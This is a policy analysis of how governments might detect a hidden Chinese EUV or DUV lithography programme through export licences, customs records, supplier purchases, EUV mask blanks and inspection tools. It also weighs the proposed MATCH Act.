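A licence application goes to the exporting country's licensing office, which may consult the defence and foreign ministries and the intelligence services. In the United States, the law generally bars the Commerce Department from publishing the details, so outsiders get little more than totals. Responsibility for licensing can also move between governments. Amuse on X cites a 2024 disclosure by ASML that licences for two of its immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, would pass from American to Dutch officials. Tracing those machines would require records from both governments.

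Licence denials should be the most useful records, because they show what a buyer wanted and could not get. EU governments share theirs and must consult each other before approving a sale that another member refused in the past three years. Wassenaar members share much less, reporting denials for ordinary dual-use goods, including chipmaking equipment, only twice a year and in aggregate. A buyer refused in Germany could try Japan, where officials might know only that Germany had refused something similar.

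An example with invented numbers shows how much a government can miss by seeing only its own suppliers' orders. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret mirror programme at 10%, and suppliers in Germany, Japan and the United States each receive an odd order. If each order is three times as likely with a programme as without one, a government that sees one order should raise its estimate to 25%. If the orders are independent of each other, a government that sees all three should raise it to 75%.

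Customs declarations cover far more goods than licences do, but in less detail. A glass-polishing machine for EUV mirrors has the same international customs code, 8464.20, as one for phone screens, and parts for all kinds of chipmaking equipment share 8486.90. Published statistics combine a month's trade, so one unusual machine can't be identified in the total. Customs officers can see the weight, value and consignee on each declaration. They need a reason to search, but could then look for optical machines with a very high price per kilogram and check the buyers against licence records.

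Suppliers often know the most about attempts to buy parts for these machines. If a mirror maker turns down a suspicious enquiry, there is no sale to license or shipment to declare, so the government may never hear of it. This matters most for EUV projection mirrors. Governments could require makers of a few listed parts to report enquiries as well as sales. This would be a small burden, since so few companies make them.

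### Ways around the records

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute concede that a buyer could evade controls on complete machines by importing restricted components through other countries and assembling them domestically. They still want complete machines controlled first, because assembling one is much harder than buying one. That order makes sense for slowing chip production, but someone trying to detect a domestically built scanner would want to start with the components.

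When goods pass through a third country, the record of their trade is split between countries. The first exporter declares a sale to Singapore or Dubai, for example, and the next seller may work under weaker rules or ignore them. Countries can also add the same item to their control lists at different times. Taiwan's list has covered EUV masks and their protective films only since February 2026, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL, which adds that orders still open at that point also needed a licence.

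A used scanner needs the same licence as a new one of the same model when it crosses a border, but Chinese customs would have no record of a sale between two companies in China. American rules do apply to some transfers within a country, but the seller would have to volunteer the information.

Small parts sent for repair can also go undetected. The EU general authorisation EU003 lets exporters return repaired listed goods to certain countries, including China, without an individual licence, if the original export had one and the repair has not improved the goods. A dishonest owner could send out a part from one machine and fit it in another after repair. Serial numbers would expose the swap only if somebody compared them.

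According to ChinaTalk, unauthorised vendors that sell parts made from leaked designs are rampant in the industry. If such a vendor is in China, its sales leave no foreign record.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would close several of these gaps. House members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced their version on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) covers chipmaking equipment "or a component therefor", including every immersion DUV machine and everything in 3B993. It would put goods with any American content under American jurisdiction, along with foreign goods whose chips were presumably made with American technology.

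Its definition of a restricted facility matters most for detection. It includes any site owned or operated by a Chinese maker or developer of chipmaking equipment, or by an organisation with a joint research agreement with one. The polishing robot has chips in its controller, so a German exporter would need a licence to send it to Aishengna, or to an optics institute working with Aishengna. But the exporter would have to know about the connection, and the Changchun start-up could still claim to make satellite mirrors.

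The bill also defines servicing broadly, as remote or on-site work that includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting. ChinaTalk notes that American toolmakers already cannot service advanced Chinese fabs, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can. The servicing clause concerns work in a restricted facility, so it might not cover repairing a part abroad, but sending the part back would be an export to that facility and would need a licence. The bill's countrywide controls exempt existing foreign-owned fabs, which leaves one lawful route into China. Inspectors would have to make sure that equipment sent to those fabs stayed there.

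Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and Washington could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. After that, if diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. Amuse on X reports a single 240-day period for the House version, the same maximum.

The bill was not law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version in April, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's annual defence bill included the measure. The administration had not endorsed it. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government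 was trying to stop it from passing. Hindustan Times expected Congress to decide within weeks whether to keep it in the final defence bill, which almost always passes.

If the bill passes, its effect on licence records would be mixed. Many more goods would need a licence, and officials would have to give Congress a yearly list of the restricted facilities, which would be a useful starting point for a search. But the bill tells officials to refuse the licences, so honest exporters would soon stop applying, and a Chinese buyer who knew the licence would be refused would have little reason to ask for one under its own name.

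## How domestic suppliers weaken purchase monitoring

A builder who buys a part inside China leaves no foreign order, licence application or customs declaration. By late 2026 Chinese firms and institutes were working on nearly every major part of a scanner, but the evidence for this work ranged from parts already used in fabs to names in a forum post. The table gives the strongest public evidence for each part.

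| Part | Chinese maker or developer | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Langdao Silex, SiCarrier, state institutes | Company claims and laboratory results |
| Drive laser for EUV | Langdao Silex | Company claim, at 1,000 watts |
| 193 nm laser | Chinese Academy of Sciences and others | Laboratory result for a new type, fab use in older machines |
| Projection optics | Changchun Institute | Use in the Shenzhen prototype, according to Reuters' sources |
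| Illuminator | Probably the same institute | Inference from the same prototype |
| Wafer stage | U-Precision | Anonymous forum post |
| Immersion system | Yuliangsheng | Tests in a fab |
| Immersion resist | Several firms | Sales, but under 1% of the market |
| Low-expansion glass | Unnamed firms | Anonymous forum post |
| Light for inspection | Hefei Lumiverse | Company claim of fab use |

### From laboratory results to fab use

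Several of the light source results are impressive physics but far from usable in a scanner. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a solid-state laser that emits 193-nanometre light without the argon and fluorine gas in commercial sources. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists create 'breakthrough' solid-state DUV laser light source for chipmaking tools* gives its power as 70 milliwatts. Production scanners use 100 to 120 watts, at least 1,400 times as much. For EUV, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that a group led by Lin Nan, a former ASML light source scientist now at a Shanghai institute, turned 52.5% of the laser's energy into EUV light. That light spans a broad band of wavelengths, and a scanner's mirrors would absorb most of it. Hutcheson describes China's electric-discharge source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. He notes that the only scanner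 ever shipped with such a source went to imec in 2011.

Instruments that inspect chips need far less light than production lithography machines. *基于高次谐波的高功率高稳定 13.5 nm 极紫外光源* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that gives 1.9 microwatts near 13.5 nanometres, less than a hundred-millionth of a production source's power, and lists chip inspection among its uses. *China Shrinks EUV* (2025), a web page from the components vendor IBS Electronics, relays a claim that at least one 14-nanometre production process uses Hefei Lumiverse's desktop source. If so, a fab may already be using domestic EUV light, but for research and inspection.

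The illuminator, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask, gets almost no public attention. Its most likely maker is the Changchun Institute, which reportedly worked on the Shenzhen prototype's optics, presumably including some illumination mirrors.

For wafer stages and glass, the most specific lead is a post by an anonymous user, tokenanalyst, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. The post lists U-Precision's magnetically levitated stages, at least two developers of carbon dioxide lasers, and unnamed firms working on low-expansion materials, mirror coatings and very large ion-beam polishing machines. The names can be checked against company records, but the post does not show that any of the parts work.

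The evidence for the immersion system is better because an immersion scanner cannot print without one. Yuliangsheng's machine has been under test at SMIC since 2025, so some Chinese system for holding water between the lens and the fast-moving wafer must work at least moderately well, although nobody has published its defect counts.

Resist is a consumable that every working scanner needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. That leaves Chinese fabs dependent on imports, but monitoring those imports hardly helps to find an undeclared immersion scanner, because hundreds of lawful machines use the same resist. Orders for EUV resist would be a better warning sign. China has no lawful EUV production, so a steady order for litres of it would be hard to explain, although a laboratory could justify a few bottles.

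### Langdao Silex's light source

Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed its EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai on 14 October 2026. The widely repeated figures were 15 watts, 100 hours and 90% domestic content. The Vanguard USA, summarising Tom's Hardware, reports that the company did not light up the machine at the fair and is the only source of information about it.

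Tom's Hardware inferred that the company's 15-watt figure is the power at the plasma, because the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light. The other specifications support this. ITHome's *朗道燧岩 EUV 光源系统样机 2026 工博会首秀* (2026) lists a 1,000-watt drive laser and a conversion efficiency above 2%, which would give a little over 20 watts of EUV light at the plasma. To get 15 watts to the entrance of the optics, the collector would have to deliver three-quarters of that light, but even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70%. The source would also be delivering 1.5% of the laser's power as EUV light, compared with about 1.25% for ASML's 250-watt source, which uses a laser of around 20 kilowatts. A two-year-old company is unlikely to have done better than ASML. The conversion efficiency could be far above 2%, but then the company would probably have advertised the higher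 number.

The list also gives a brightness of 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle) and a plasma 60 micrometres wide. A plasma that size emitting 15 watts evenly into a half-sphere would be about eight times as bright. The two figures probably come from different settings or different points in the machine. Brightness matters most to makers of inspection instruments, who need a small, intense spot, so the company may be targeting them.

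Even if the claim is accurate, it is weak evidence of endurance. At the laser's top rate of 20,000 pulses a second, 100 hours is about seven billion pulses, while ASML's collectors were already lasting more than 100 billion by 2014. A run without a collector would also avoid the hardest problem, keeping tin off the mirror.

Langdao has not said whether the 90% refers to the number of components, their value or something else. A share by number would not show whether the most important parts are domestic. Suppose a light source has 1,000 parts, and 20 of them determine its power and lifetime. A maker who imported all 20, along with 80 ordinary valves and connectors, could claim 90%. So could a maker who had replaced all 20 and still imported 100 ordinary parts. The first could not build another machine without foreign help, but the second probably could. The percentage also depends on whether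 the maker counts subcomponents separately, because a Chinese laser with foreign windows and power supplies could count as one domestic part.

According to UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, staff at the fair said that the remaining 10% is mainly key components whose import is blocked, and that Chinese versions exist but are less stable. They would not name the components. A list of them would be much more useful to an investigator than the percentage, because a programme would still try to get those parts abroad.

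The source is far from ready for use in a production scanner. Langdao's higher-power line has only passed a proof of principle, and the staff expected even the low-power source to take three to five years to reach volume production. ASML is also raising the power of its sources. Jacobs, in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*, reports 600-watt sources in its latest production machines and a 1,000-watt source running in its laboratory.

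Langdao's separate business in high-power carbon dioxide lasers may matter more for purchase monitoring than its work on light sources. TRUMPF (2025) calls its EUV laser partnership with ASML exclusive, so an enquiry from anyone else would stand out. A programme that could buy from Langdao would not need to approach TRUMPF.

### The need moves upstream

When a Chinese firm replaces an imported part with its own, it still needs machines and materials to make that part. A mirror maker needs polishing and coating machines, instruments that measure the surface, and low-expansion glass. A laser maker needs windows that survive the beam and large power supplies. A resist maker needs very pure resins and light-sensitive chemicals. For a few years, outsiders may be able to monitor these purchases instead of imports of the finished parts.

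Upstream purchases give earlier warning than orders for finished parts, but there are fewer of them to detect. Ten EUV scanners with a year's spares need about 140 finished mirrors, so a programme that bought them abroad would have to keep ordering. If one polishing machine finishes four mirrors a year (a guess based on the months each mirror takes), 18 machines could make all 140 in two years. The programme could buy those machines in a single order, perhaps under the name of a telescope maker, and use them for a decade. After that order, an outsider would see only spare parts and service visits. If the forum post is right about Chinese ion-beam machines, some of the upstream warning signs are already disappearing.

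Grouping purchases by the workshop that buys the goods makes it easier to count the remaining tripwires. A mirror maker that buys glass and a polishing machine through the same trader will probably hide both purchases or neither, so they should count as one tripwire. The table groups purchases this way for a programme that wants production EUV scanners, under two assumptions about 2030. The first is that Chinese firms can make good enough lasers and wafer stages but still import EUV resist and what they need to make mirrors. The second is that they can also make the resist, the glass and the mirror-making machines, and import only measuring instruments and raw chemicals.

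| Workshop | Late 2026 | 2030, lasers and stages replaced | 2030, nearly everything replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Upstream: glass and machines | Upstream: glass and machines | Upstream: measuring instruments |
| Light source | Finished part: large drive laser | Upstream: windows and power supplies | None |
| Wafer stage | Finished part: stage | Upstream: position sensors | None |
| Resist | Finished product: EUV resist | Finished product: EUV resist | Upstream: raw chemicals |
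| Tripwires left | 4 (3 finished, 1 upstream) | 4 (1 finished, 3 upstream) | 2 (both upstream) |

Under the first assumption, the number of purchases that could reveal a programme does not fall, but most become harder to notice because many more innocent buyers want power supplies and sensors. If an observer notices half of all purchases of finished parts and 15% of upstream ones (both invented numbers), the chance of noticing at least one is 89% today, 69% under the first assumption and 28% under the second. Under the second, seeing nothing would be very weak evidence that no programme existed. Even the 89% may be too high, because the Shenzhen prototype's parts raised no public alarm. If the observer notices only 20% of finished-part purchases and 5% of upstream ones, the chance today is about 51%.

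Both assumptions imply faster progress than most forecasts do. UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. But an undeclared machine could perform much worse than a viable one, and an inspectorate that wants records from before 2030 has to start collecting them now.

An immersion programme starts with fewer purchases that could expose it. Resist and most lasers could be for lawful scanners in China, so only the optics and the stage would raise suspicion. Builders have reportedly found Zeiss lenses on the second-hand market.

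Some proposed export controls would remove sales records for a part just as it became harder to track. Sterling of Reuters describes the MATCH Act as an effort to keep China from getting tools that it cannot make itself. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* reports that lawmakers asked in an earlier letter for restrictions on virtually all chipmaking tools except those that China can make. That exception makes sense for blocking sales but would be a mistake for detection, because a builder whose domestic parts are unstable may still prefer foreign ones. Governments could allow such sales and still require exporters to report them.

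### Do tighter controls speed this up?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters on 14 October 2026 that the MATCH Act, which would further restrict immersion DUV sales to China, would speed up China's development of rival machines. He acknowledged that limiting sales "might slow down China" but said it would not stop the country from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

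ASML has a lot of money at stake. China's share of its system sales rose from 14% to 23% that quarter, and Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. But the mechanism he describes is plausible. A new scanner maker needs a fab to run its machines for months and report the faults, and a fab has little reason to spend that time while it can buy better ones. If SMIC's ASML machines stopped working, it would have to take Yuliangsheng's more seriously.

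The history gives Dassen only partial support. Shanghai set up Aishengna in August 2023, as the Netherlands was tightening its DUV controls. But SMEE had a prototype in 2011, eight years before the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale, so Beijing wanted its own machines long before it lost access to ASML's best. Nobody can know how fast China would have moved without the controls.

Advocates of wider controls mostly base their case on the chips China can make now. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that China's existing DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and they want to restrict servicing of those machines. The Center for a New American Security considers China's access to older immersion machines a greater risk than its EUV prototype, according to TrendForce. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls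 for countrywide controls that include components and consumables. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry, according to IO+.

The evidence is strong on chip output but much weaker on substitution. If China will build its own industry regardless, export controls cannot be the cause, but they could still affect when it happens. Moolenaar gave no evidence about the timing.

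A ban on servicing would hurt Chinese fabs sooner than a ban on sales, and would probably push them towards domestic scanners sooner. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without servicing, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also forecasts that an abrupt cutoff would degrade production at the two companies. Dassen and his opponents could both be right, since a ban could leave China with fewer AI chips in 2028 but more domestic scanners in 2030.

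Controls on components probably work differently from controls on whole machines. A fab that cannot buy an ASML scanner becomes a customer for a Chinese one, while a Chinese builder who cannot buy a stable part has to wait or accept a worse one. Langdao's staff described this problem with parts, and The Information's sources blamed delays at local suppliers for holding back DUV production in 2026. The evidence is thin, since companies like to blame suppliers and sanctions, but it suggests that controls on parts slow the builders down. Dassen was arguing against limits on immersion machines, whereas the House committee's amended bill comes closer to addressing parts, because it would have American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment such as DUV light sources.

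Chinese chipmakers will keep switching to domestic suppliers even if the bill fails. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports that Bernstein expects these suppliers' share of China's market for wafer-making equipment to grow from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028. That forecast covers every kind of chipmaking machine, and lithography machines are among the hardest to replace. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects domestic lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in making the controls look futile.

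If the bill passes, what SMIC does with Yuliangsheng's machines would be a fair test of Dassen's prediction. His case would be much stronger if SMIC moved them from trials to production within a year or so of losing ASML's engineers.

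## Looking for EUV masks and the machines that make and inspect them

A Chinese builder who had replaced every foreign part in an EUV scanner would still need masks to print anything. An EUV mask is a mirror with an absorbing pattern on top, whereas a DUV mask is a clear plate of fused silica that light shines through, with a thin film that darkens parts of it. Both are about 15 centimetres square and 6 millimetres thick, but neither works in a scanner made for the other. Very few companies supply the plates for EUV masks or the machines that inspect them. China has no lawful EUV production, so nobody there has an ordinary commercial reason to buy many of these plates or machines.

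### From glass to blank

A mask maker starts with a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern on it yet. AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks* lists the steps: make low-expansion glass, polish and clean it, deposit the films and coat it with resist. The main film is the same stack of molybdenum and silicon layers as on a scanner's mirrors. A thin ruthenium layer protects it, and the absorber goes on top.

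The glass matters because the mask warms up as it absorbs light. If a fused silica mask warmed by one degree, its pattern, which is about 13 centimetres long, would grow by about 66 nanometres. That is 16 nanometres on the wafer after the scanner's fourfold reduction, and layers have to line up to within one or two nanometres. A scanner can correct for growth that is even across the mask, but not for all of the uneven growth. Low-expansion glass grows about 50 times less. A dim prototype would hardly warm its mask, though, so a programme could probably use ordinary fused silica in its early years.

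The structure of the coating is largely public. *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) describes how researchers measured the layers inside a commercial blank with X-rays and EUV light. Keeping the coating clean is much harder than learning its structure. Blank makers needed more than a decade to get from hundreds of defects per plate to fewer than ten, according to *晶片產業之戰* (2026), a long article on China's mask industry from the Hong Kong news site HK01.

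Two Japanese companies, AGC and HOYA, sell almost all EUV blanks. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, a market research report, puts their combined share of sales at about 93% and AGC's alone at more than 59%. AGC's figure is hard to reconcile with HOYA's *Review of Operations*, where HOYA claims an "exceptionally high" share and says it is the primary supplier for the most advanced chips.

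Estimates of the market's size differ even more. For 2024, QYResearch put it at $259 million and Valuates Reports (2025) at $591 million. AGC (2023) set a sales target of 40 billion yen for 2025, and the company expected to reach it a year early, according to Quartr's *AGC (5201) IR Day 2024 Day 2 summary*. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about $265 million, more than QYResearch's figure for the whole industry. If AGC had 59% of the market, the total was about $450 million. If the Valuates estimate is right, AGC had 45%.

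The estimated number of blanks depends on their price. According to HK01, an EUV blank with strict defect limits often costs more than $100,000, about ten times as much as an ordinary DUV blank. At that price, sales of $450 million to $590 million would mean 4,500 to 5,900 blanks a year, and at half that price, 9,000 to 12,000. The only public count comes from a 2019 survey, cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *2022 Survey*, in which 11 mask makers reported 2,789 EUV masks among almost 600,000 masks of all kinds. ASML's EUV fleet has grown several times over since then, which favours the upper end of the range. A range of 5,000 to 12,000 is good enough for what follows. Readers who need a better figure can buy SEMI's *Photomask Characterization*, which forecasts mask demand by type of lithography.

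China appears to make no EUV blanks commercially. HK01 reports that an embargo has kept foreign ones out of the mainland and that domestic makers have no substitute. Chinese firms do have some of the skills. Zhongke Zhuoer's product director told HK01 that the company already ships polished plates to the Japanese blank makers HOYA and Shin-Etsu. In March 2026 the Chinese company Juhe Materials completed its purchase of a blank business from South Korea's SK Enpulse, according to CFi.CN's *空白掩膜版国产替代加速* (2026), but that business makes blanks for DUV.

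China has nonetheless made a few EUV masks. At a 2024 lithography conference, a Shanghai company presented work on an EUV mask inspection machine. According to HK01, the presenters thanked Chinese suppliers and universities for providing EUV masks, and a Chinese blank maker for quartz plates. A prototype needs only test masks, so analysts should not expect foreign purchases of blanks to reveal a programme at that stage.

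### Writing the pattern

A mask shop writes the pattern into the resist with electrons, then etches it into the absorber. Older mask-writing machines shape a single beam into small rectangles and flash them onto the plate one after another, so the writing time grows with the number of flashes. If each flash takes 0.2 microseconds, including the pause before the next, a pattern of 200 billion flashes takes 11 hours. A pattern of a trillion takes 56 hours, long enough for the machine to drift and slightly misplace the last features.

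A multi-beam writer sweeps about 260,000 beams over the plate at once and switches each one on or off, so every pattern takes about the same time. In a survey reported by TMCnet (2020), mask makers reported an average of 12.14 hours per mask. The two firms that sell these machines, IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, both presented improvements in 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Photomask Japan 2025 a strong signal for the future of our industry*. No Chinese company appears to sell a multi-beam writer.

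EUV masks need multi-beam writers more than most masks do because their details are finer and the resists that can record them need a larger dose of electrons. Aki Fujimura, whose company D2S manages the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, said in 2022 that "production EUV masks are all being written by multi-beam writers" (TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth*). But the firms making those masks can buy whichever writer they like. A programme with a few single-beam writers could write the same masks slowly, which would be enough for a research machine.

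### Defects under the surface

Most mask defects are on the surface, where a microscope can find them, but an EUV mask can also have defects under its coating. A particle or pit on the glass, a few nanometres high or deep, shifts every layer above it slightly out of place. The coating often evens out the bump or dip as it builds up, so the top surface looks almost flat.

EUV light penetrates dozens of layers, so the bump still affects it. The bump shortens the light's path by twice its own height, so a bump of 3.4 nanometres shifts the light by half a wavelength, which is enough to cancel the light around it and print a dark spot on every wafer. A one-nanometre bump shifts EUV light by 15% of a wavelength, but it shifts the 193-nanometre light in an ordinary inspection machine by only 1%, and that light barely gets past the top layers. TMTPost's *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* (2026) explains that electron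 beams also have trouble getting through the coating.

Actinic inspection, which uses light of the same wavelength as the scanner, solves this problem. The Japanese company Lasertec (2025) says its ACTIS A150, from 2019, was the first such machine for finished masks. *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (Min, 2024) reports that an actinic machine used on masks for memory and processor chips found the buried defects and raised fewer false alarms over flaws that would never print. According to Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026), the newest model is three times as fast as the A150.

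A mask maker who knows where the defects are can shift the pattern slightly so that the absorber covers them, since a bump under a dark area does no harm. HK01 reports fewer than 0.05 defects per square centimetre for HOYA's latest EUV blanks, which could still leave up to seven in the area that holds the pattern. If the absorber covered half the mask and the maker placed the pattern blindly, the chance of hiding all seven would be less than one in a hundred. With exact coordinates, a computer can try thousands of positions to look for one that hides them all.

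### Working without it

A programme can do without actinic inspection, though with drawbacks. In Fujimura and Willis (2024), *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*, industry experts estimated that 30% of EUV masks were inspected this way in 2023 and predicted 63% for 2026. These figures are opinions, not counts, but by 2023 fabs had been selling EUV chips for four years, apparently with most of their masks checked by other means.

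The usual substitute is to print with the mask and look for faults that repeat at the same place in every field. This works well, but it requires a working scanner and finds a defect only after the mask shop has used a blank and half a day of writing time. If one mask in ten had a hidden defect that ruins a chip, a design with 20 EUV layers would have a clean set of masks only 12% of the time. On average, two of the 20 masks would need replacing, so the fab would lose weeks to test printing but use only a few extra blanks.

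Mask defects do more damage when the chips are AI processors. A scanner's field can hold eight small phone chips, so a mask defect spoils one in eight. The largest AI chips each fill the whole field, so the same defect appears in every chip on the wafer. Because an AI chip consists mostly of identical blocks, designers can save many of the chips by switching off the faulty part, but a defect in the circuits that connect the blocks makes every chip useless. A programme aiming to make AI processors would therefore have a strong motive to get an actinic machine once it moved beyond research.

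### Repair and pellicles

A repair machine removes excess absorber or adds what is missing with a fine electron beam and a reactive gas. It cannot reach a buried bump, but it can trim the absorber next to the bump to let more light through. The shop then has to check that the repair prints correctly. Zeiss makes a microscope for this, the AIMS EUV, which lights the mask as a scanner does. China has no known equivalent. ZEISS (2025) announced that the first two microscopes of a new generation were running at two chipmakers, and ZEISS's *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026) claims that the new model serves all the leading chipmakers.

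The last part is the pellicle, a membrane stretched a few millimetres above the mask to keep particles out of focus. EUV pellicles are only tens of nanometres thick, much thinner than those on DUV masks. Mitsui Chemicals in Japan makes them under a licence from ASML. Even a good one absorbs about a tenth of the light, and the light crosses it twice, so the scanner loses about a fifth of its power. A developer with a weak source would leave it off and clean the mask more often. Pellicles also make actinic inspection more useful. Lasertec's *Actinic EUV Patterned Mask Inspection System* can check a mask with its pellicle on, while ordinary inspection light does not get through the usual EUV membrane.

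### How many masks a programme needs

The table gives estimated needs for one year for a research campaign, for one chip design in pilot production and for five designs in volume production on about ten scanners. The research campaign uses ten test masks. The pilot design has 20 EUV layers, and half of its masks need one revision. With a spare copy of the final set, that makes 50 masks. Each of the five volume designs also has 20 layers, with two copies of each mask, and the fab needs another 100 masks for revisions and wear. A beginner spoils many blanks, so the assumed yields are a third for research, half for the pilot and three-quarters for volume. Mask makers surveyed in 2020 reported an EUV yield of 91%, up from 74% a year earlier.

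| | Research campaign | One design in pilot production | Five designs in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished masks | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| Blanks (research includes 10 for practice) | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| Cost of blanks at $100,000 each | $4 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Share of world sales of 5,000 to 12,000 | Under 1% | 1% to 2% | 3% to 8% |
| Writing time, multi-beam, 12 hours a mask | 15 days | 50 days | 200 days |

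All of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. They would also be much lower if the state used EUV for only the five hardest layers of each chip. The pilot design would then need about 25 blanks.

World sales figures would reveal none of these programmes, because HOYA expects the market to grow by more than 10% a year. That is at least 500 blanks, which is more than the volume programme would use. Customs statistics would not reveal them either, because the international codes do not separate EUV blanks from other blanks. A Chinese company told HK01 that the country's mask shops need about 120,000 blanks a month, while domestic makers can supply 2,000 or 3,000. Imports would therefore be around 1.4 million a year, and 400 EUV blanks would be 0.03% of that.

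An official who could see individual customs declarations would have a better chance of spotting a shipment of blanks. A blank weighs about a third of a kilogram, so at $100,000 it is worth some $300,000 a kilogram, which ought to stand out for a glass plate. AGC and HOYA know their EUV customers by name and would notice even a small order from a new one, so a programme's best way to get blanks would be through an existing customer.

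### What each purchase would prove

Blanks are the best sign of production when a mask shop orders them every month but has no declared EUV customer. A university might buy a few low-grade blanks, but nobody buys a hundred good ones a year for research. If the shop does have declared customers, an inspector could compare the number of blanks it bought with the number of masks it delivered and scrapped. Suppose a shop buys 1,000 blanks, makes 910 good masks and reports only 850. It could send the other 60 to a hidden scanner, which is enough for the pilot design, and its claimed yield of 85% would seem plausible. To catch this, the inspector would have to ask for the scrapped plates and check their serial numbers.

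An order for an ACTIS machine or an AIMS EUV microscope would be almost as telling, since neither has a use outside EUV. It would show that the buyer had, or expected to have, masks good enough to be worth checking, though an institute that develops inspection methods might also want one. The suppliers would certainly notice such an order. Global Market Insights estimates the EUV mask inspection market at $1.15 billion in 2025 and gives Lasertec 82.6% of it. According to figures collected by the data site Envalith, Intel, TSMC and Samsung account for about 80% of Lasertec's sales. But the public might not notice, because Japanese companies have to name only customers that bring in at least a tenth of their sales, and one machine would probably be a few per cent of Lasertec's. A report that Lasertec had sold "a mask inspection machine" to a Chinese company would prove nothing without the model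 number, because Lasertec also sells machines for the masks of much older chips.

A programme might never place such an order. The Shanghai company's prototype has produced images using synchrotron light, and TMTPost lists half a dozen Chinese firms and university groups developing small EUV sources, several of them for inspection, though most are at an early stage. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland aims to inspect a whole mask in seven hours with its own research instrument. A Chinese synchrotron tool that matched this speed could check the pilot design's 50 masks in about 15 days of beam time. For a small programme, bookings at China's synchrotrons may be a better sign than foreign orders.

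An order for EUV pellicles would be a strong sign of EUV work, because DUV masks use a different, thicker kind. But a developer can go without pellicles.

Buying a multi-beam mask writer is only weak evidence of a secret EUV programme. These machines also write masks for immersion DUV, and they make it practical to use curved shapes, which print more accurately than rectangles but would take a single-beam writer far too long. In the survey by Fujimura and Willis, 70% of respondents considered such shapes useful for advanced chips made without EUV. Chinese fabs that rely on multiple patterning have good reason to want them, and SMIC belongs to the eBeam Initiative, according to the group's 2025 survey release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese mask shop would try to buy a multi-beam writer 80% of the time with a secret EUV programme and 60% of the time without one. The likelihood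 ratio would be 1.3. One machine would also have time to write all the masks for the volume programme, so a shop that already owned one for DUV would not need another. Repair machines and polishing equipment are even weaker evidence, because every advanced mask shop and blank maker needs them.

Immersion DUV leaves no such trace, because a Chinese immersion scanner can use the same masks as an ASML one, and Chinese fabs order those masks all the time. A design with 40 immersion exposures needs about 40 masks, a tiny fraction of the 120,000 blanks China uses each month. The hidden machine might not need its own set, since a mask lasts for many thousands of wafers and a fab could move it from a declared scanner between runs. Almost all of China's blanks for 193-nanometre light still come from HOYA and Shin-Etsu, and a consultant to a Japanese supplier told HK01 that some orders now require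 more detail about the end user. Those records could help an analyst estimate how many advanced designs Chinese fabs are working on, but they would not show which scanner printed them.

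## Finding the site: buildings, electricity and supplies

A scanner made entirely of Chinese parts and printing from Chinese masks still needs a building with electricity, cooling and gas. An analyst who suspects such a scanner exists might start with a list of thousands of industrial buildings and try to cut it to a few that deserve a closer look. Which buildings belong on the list depends on how far the programme has got. A prototype can stand alone in a laboratory, but a production scanner is of little use away from the machines that coat, etch and measure wafers between exposures. Looking for a production scanner therefore mostly means looking for an advanced fab, or a hidden room inside a known one.

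### What the building has to provide

A scanner works in a cleanroom, where filtered air flows down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor. A fab therefore has at least three levels: air-handling equipment at the top, the cleanroom in the middle, and a basement for pumps, power supplies and, in EUV fabs, the drive lasers. From outside, it is a tall, wide block with few windows. Many other buildings look like this, and various industries use cleanrooms (*A Fly on the Wall*, 2024).

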